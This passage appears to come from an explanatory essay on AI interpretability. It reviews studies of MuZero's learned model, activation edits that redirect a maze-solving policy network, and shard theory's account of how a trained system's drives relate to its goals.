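MuZero, the program introduced in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), learns a model of this kind and plans with a tree search. Its model predicts rewards, values and likely moves, and is never trained to predict the next screen or board. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested how much planning such a model supports. They trained 30 copies of MuZero to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a simulated spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout.

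The model's predictions for MuZero's own policy were accurate a short way ahead but got worse with distance. They were also worse for action sequences that MuZero rarely chose. In the pole and spacecraft tasks, a model from early in training badly misjudged the policies that the same agent developed later. A search that relies on the early model may therefore fail to recognise a much better policy.

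MuZero normally directs its search towards moves that its network already favours. When the researchers removed this guidance, search with the learned model worked somewhat in the pole task, though far less well than the same search with the true rules, and it failed completely in the other two tasks. With the guidance, planning gave a limited improvement in the pole and spacecraft tasks, but in Breakout it did no better than following the network's preferred moves.

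He and colleagues conclude that the guidance keeps the search where the model is accurate. MuZero's tree search is a general method, but the program has no separate goal input because its model predicts the rewards. The experiments tested new policies under the old rewards. Planning for a new goal would probably be harder still, since the model may have discarded information that the goal depends on. He and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to programs that train their models differently, and suspect that learning to predict observations might help a model generalise when data are scarce.

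### Redirecting a network in a maze

Researchers have tried changing a trained network's destination directly. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studied a network that had learned to find a piece of cheese in mazes without loops. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right corner region. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. In about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose between them, it reached the cheese 71% of the time. It was more likely to reach the cheese when the straight-line distance was short, even after the researchers controlled for walking distance, the only distance that should matter to an ideal planner.

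Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 grids of numbers about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they raised a single number in one of those 11 grids, out of 32,768 numbers across all 128, the network often went towards the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure this more carefully, they removed the cheese and tried to send the network to every open square. For each target, they calculated the geometric mean of the probabilities that the network would take each correct step on the direct route. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 when they edited one grid and 0.695 when they edited all 11. These are per-step probabilities. If every step had the average probability, the network would follow a ten-step route without a mistake 1.3% of the time with one grid edited and 2.6% with all 11. It could still reach the target after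 hesitating or turning back, so its success rate could be higher.

The edits worked less well for targets far from the route to the top-right corner. Placing real cheese on the target worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also respond to cheese. In a separate test on 200 mazes, the researchers copied in the 11 grids from a maze with the cheese in a different place. This changed the network's preferred move at the point of choice in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes.

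These edits may have changed the network's information about the cheese instead of its goal, much like showing it cheese that is not there. When the researchers subtracted the pattern of activity that the cheese normally causes, the network usually behaved as if they had hidden the cheese. If the edits had replaced the goal, the network would still have registered where the cheese was but gone somewhere else. The study also did not examine how the network finds its way, so it is not evidence that a planner received the new destination.

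The network's pull towards the corner seems to be separate from its pull towards the cheese. The researchers strengthened the corner pull by adding a different pattern of activity, and they could do this while also making the network ignore the cheese. However, subtracting this corner pattern did not weaken the corner pull.

Later experiments redirected something closer to a plan. Bush and colleagues edited arrows in Sokoban, which changed the routes, but the boxes still had to reach the same targets. Anthropic's researchers injected rhyme words into Claude 3.5 Haiku, and these served as small goals for a line of verse, but this is little evidence that the same mechanism would work with a different kind of goal.

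### Many drives and no single goal

The maze network seems to have at least two goals, each active in different circumstances. Mini and colleagues suggest that the same may be true of trained networks in general. Their view is close to *shard theory*, which Quintin Pope, Alex Turner (who supervised the maze study) and others developed. In this theory, a trained system has many drives, or shards, that become active in particular contexts. Ruthenis drew heavily on shard theory in *Convergence Towards World-Models*, and suspects that the heuristics described there are the same thing as shards.

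Suppose the besieged thermostat has one shard that becomes active when the room cools, another when fuel runs low and a third when strangers approach. Each can give the shared planner a goal, so the planner is retargetable and receives a new goal several times a day. But if someone replaced its current goal with "keep the cellar dry", the change would last only until the next shard became active. Shards therefore count against Wentworth's plan to replace a single outermost goal. They do not count against a goal-agnostic planner, since serving many shards is a good reason for a planner to accept many goals.

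To make the new goal permanent, someone would have to disconnect the shards. Shah raised this problem with Wentworth when he asked about the part of a system that chooses goals for the search. If the system would work just as well with one goal wired in, why had training not already wired one in?

In Ruthenis's account, heuristics gain weight when they do well, and when two conflict, the heavier one usually wins. An early heuristic can gain so much weight that a more accurate one never displaces it. For example, a thermostat might first learn to keep the radiator hot, which usually keeps the room warm, and go on doing so after someone moves the radiator outside. Ruthenis also expects some pressure to combine a system's drives, because acting on them one at a time can leave none of them satisfied. The system might calculate a weighted average of its drives and pursue that consistently. It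 would then have a single goal for researchers to find and edit. Ruthenis suspects that humans sometimes combine their drives this way, when they reflect on their values instead of acting on autopilot.

A system could also be between the two. Its planner might accept the goal "keep the cellar dry" and produce good plans for months, while an old shard still shut the cellar vents whenever the room got cold. Researchers who replaced the goal in summer would have to keep testing until winter to discover the shard.
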